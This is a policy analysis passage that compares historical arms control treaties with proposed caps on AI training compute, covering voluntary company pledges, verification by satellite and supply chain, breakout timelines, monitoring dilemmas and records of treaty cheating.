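Observing the limits also took little effort at first in both periods. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Staying within the limits for another year would therefore have required few changes. But without an agreement, each country will tend to plan for the worst the other might do, and those plans take years to reverse.

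In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) hopes that shared norms can partly make up for missing treaties. She suggests that nuclear powers begin by repeating earlier statements about the danger of nuclear war, as the three presidents did in Shenzhen. Such statements may make the use of nuclear weapons less likely, but they contain no numerical limit that a government could comply with or violate.

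### Voluntary limits among AI companies

Some AI developers now propose to limit themselves before any law requires it. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several of the company's actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

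A pledge on the SALT model would be conditional, with each company staying below a stated level as long as its main rivals did. The companies have not agreed on a level, and the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining loss shows how hard it would be to choose one. They also can't see each other's training runs. Amodei supports embedding outside evaluators in each company, who could provide some of this information if they were allowed to tell one company that another had exceeded the level. Much of what evaluators see is currently confidential.

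A voluntary compute limit would also involve more parties than SALT, in which two governments could watch each other. A pledge among the leading American companies would leave out Chinese developers, just as New START left out China. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government approved it. Partly for these reasons, a voluntary limit would work best as a temporary measure while legislators wrote a binding one. The SALT pledges served as a similar stopgap during the START talks.

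Amodei argues that responsible companies can get rivals to copy their good practices, because job candidates and customers reward those practices. This is plausible for evaluations and published risk reports, which are fairly cheap, but less plausible for a limit that makes a company delay a model worth billions in sales. Reagan observed SALT II while it required him to give up only old submarines that were due for retirement anyway, and stopped when it would have required him to give up more. None of the AI pledges has yet lasted long enough to show what a company will do when keeping its pledge requires a larger sacrifice.

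## Where counting weapons and capping compute differ

Arms treaties limited ships, missiles and tanks, which differ in kind from compute. Most of the debate over whether arms control is a good model for AI concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale, but they also differ greatly. Software is intangible, AI changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on its danger.

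Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence and learn which policies failed. They also find it easier to discuss ambitious proposals because statesmen once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but copying a treaty's rules does. Anyone drafting a compute cap therefore needs to know whether each difference undermines every cap or only some designs.

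### An input instead of a weapon

Rival navies feared the battleship itself, whereas computation is an input to an AI system, and measuring it does not show what the finished system can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, a result that trained experts on either side could check. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

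However, governments have controlled inputs before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the ingredients of chemical weapons, and some of the researchers cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* consider it a strong analogy for compute controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI system to enriching uranium, since each needs an input that is hard to produce and happens at sites outsiders can detect. SALT I also counted launchers, even though the superpowers feared other things more.

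The uranium comparison gets weaker with time. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold each year. This is a serious objection to a fixed FLOP ceiling, but a weaker one to a ceiling that is lowered on a schedule or backed by tests of finished models.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" because a model's parameter count does not track its capability. But the main proposals count operations or chips, not parameters. Tonnage was also a poor measure of fighting strength, as the British and Americans found in 1929. Still, its meaning stayed roughly the same for a decade, while that of a FLOP ceiling would not.

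### Models that nobody can scrap

The Washington powers could eliminate a battleship by breaking it up, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A government that deletes one copy cannot be sure that it was the last. Hatz reports that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

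START let governments build up their arsenals and reduce them later, but a compute treaty could not do the same with models. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. If they wait, they will also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

This difference counts against any cap adopted too late, and against bans on possessing large models whose weights are already public. It does not undermine a timely ban on new training or a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, move and destroy.

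### Chips with civilian customers

McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies drive progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics.

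A limit on total chips would therefore affect many companies that train nothing dangerous. A limit on the compute used in each training run would hardly restrict these companies, though inspectors might still need to enter their data centres to check for forbidden runs.

Private ownership also has an advantage for enforcement, because there are few large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so one government could enforce a cap on most of the world's capacity through five companies.

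Renting compute makes a per-run limit harder to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a comparison with bank customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting threshold. A developer could split one training run among several cloud providers, and inspectors would notice only if they could combine the providers' records. A limit on chips is harder to evade this way because it does not depend on who is using the chips.

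### A lead that may be decisive

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. A few more missiles changed little when each side could already destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly doesn't have this reason for restraint. Its rival might welcome an agreement, but the leader would be giving up the monopoly it expects.

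This argument has some historical support. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast two attempts at nuclear control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international body, because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other.

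If both governments believed that whichever gained a decisive lead could safely use it, they would be unlikely to accept or keep any meaningful compute cap, however well designed. Scher and colleagues reject that belief because they think a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as its rivals. Governments that came to share this view would have a reason for restraint similar to the one nuclear powers have, but a treaty cannot persuade them of it.

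The Baruch Plan's failure is evidence against a narrower set of proposals, those that lock in one country's advantage, such as a freeze on unequal chip stocks. An equal limit on each training run would look fairer to the country behind but less attractive to the leader, because the follower could catch up. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months.

### Few factories and visible sites

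Some differences make compute easier to limit than weapons. Nuclear powers made their warheads in secret state plants, but AI chips come from a narrow commercial supply chain. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent by value of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of one essential kind of advanced chip packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A treaty organisation could count most new chips by monitoring a few plants.

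This advantage may not last. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that the half-life of Western control over key parts of the supply chain is five to ten years. Existing controls also have gaps. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Both problems make any cap harder to enforce, especially one adopted late.

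Large sites are also hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had a combined power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, analysts can find such sites by their huge cooling machines. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and nearby substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements.

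Epoch AI acknowledges the limits of this method, warning in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Each could hold almost 100,000 H100-equivalents. Images also do not show who is using a site, or how much. The method could therefore help verify limits on the largest facilities, but would be little help in verifying a limit of 16 chips.

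### The time a training run takes

A large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished, as Daley points out, so others have a chance to stop it. The time they have depends on the size of the run and the cluster. The table assumes 100,000 H100s working at half their theoretical speed.

| Size of run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23 days |
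| 10^27 FLOP | 7.7 months |

Suppose that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. With a ceiling of 10^24, inspectors who monitor the cluster continuously could detect the violation after six hours and would have about three weeks to stop the run. If the ceiling were 10^26, the dangerous model would be complete when the developer crossed the limit. Long training runs are therefore an argument for low ceilings and continuous monitoring, but they do not help a treaty that relies on annual reports. Daley writes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning.

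The warning time also shrinks as the number of chips grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Neither advances, but both keep installing chips, and computing capacity doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

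With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the agreement. The date depends on Gan's assumptions:

| Assumption | Cooperation remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
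| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not worthwhile even at the start |

These figures come from an invented scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of real national capabilities. The mechanism is still a good reason not to cap training while leaving chip production unlimited. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place could let a country break out quickly. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

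### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

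Daley expects a similar dispute over compute, made worse by a feedback loop:

1. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors ask for data on chips, connections and workloads.
2. The same data could reveal a company's methods, a country's bottlenecks or the sites that do secret military work. Better analysis, including by AI, extracts more of these secrets.
3. The inspected country restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
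4. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access.

Coe and Vaynman had already described the basic conflict between transparency and security. Daley adds that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder, because the inspected country must consider everything a rival might infer from the data, now or later.

As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterability". The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected and kept. The covers placed over warheads during New START inspections served a similar purpose. Daley considers the approach unproven for computing clusters against a hostile state. Scientists from both countries could test the methods before negotiations begin, as an international group did for two decades before the Comprehensive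 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

Daley gives no case in which better sensors by themselves made an agreement harder to reach, so the loop is a plausible hypothesis. It applies most strongly to limits on training runs, because inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing. Checking a limit on the number of chips at known sites would expose less, as counting silos did in 1972.

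### Cheating under earlier treaties

In an article published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology. They expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese government would protect its own. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and a long record of Soviet and Russian violations. They also think China favours limits because it is behind.

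The R Street Institute adds two cases. Japan openly left the naval treaties and built warships without regard to their limits, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The institute recommends that the United States talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding.

These cases support different conclusions. Versailles failed because the other powers would not enforce it, and no compute cap could survive without enforcement either. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it is evidence against unverified bans. Japan's withdrawal from the Washington limits is weaker evidence than the institute suggests, because the limits ended for everyone at the same time. The false tonnage figures Japan gave for its cruisers are a better example of cheating.

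The SALT II dispute over the SS-25 likewise concerned a missile's design, not the number of launchers. The record of cheating is therefore a strong argument against rules that outsiders can barely check, such as a ban on research or a limit on very small clusters, but a weaker one against limits on large, declared facilities.

Dodge and Hochberg instead argue that the United States and its allies should deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, a policy that does not depend on Chinese honesty. But they also write that computing time and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", which is in tension with a plan to track chips and cloud customers around the world. Their point about China's motive applies mainly to limits that hold the leader back while the follower catches up, not to a freeze on chip stocks.

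### What supporters take from precedent

Supporters of a cap treat the older treaties as only a partial precedent. The speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* said the proposed measures "have been done before to some extent", but warned the audience not to think of the plan as normal.

In *The Coalition* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds none of the usual comparisons satisfactory as a whole. Non-proliferation agreements keep a dangerous technology from spreading, whereas the institute's plan would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing it in the first place. The institute prefers a comparison with wartime coalitions, such as the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany, though it admits that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army and not external in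 the same way.

The precedents show that rivals sometimes accept numerical limits, but not that they would accept one on a technology that both expect to be profitable and possibly decisive.

### The decline of verified treaties

Rivals now sign far fewer treaties with inspections than they did in the 1990s. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

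Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that this time has passed. The count fits their explanation but does not prove it. START I inspections continued until 2009, so the United States and Russia had less need for new ones in the 2000s.

The study concerns military AI, and its recommendation would not suit a compute cap. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states proceed without the great powers, as 111 states did when they signed the convention on cluster munitions without the United States, Russia and China. A compute cap without the United States and China would leave out the countries that do most frontier AI development.

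The decline most weakens the case for designs that need foreign inspectors inside data centres from the first day, as the 2025 draft agreement does. A limit that countries could check using satellites and sales records would require less trust, though it could cover only large sites. New START's negotiators could start from inspections that the United States and Russia had practised for 15 years, whereas the United States and China have no bilateral arms inspections.
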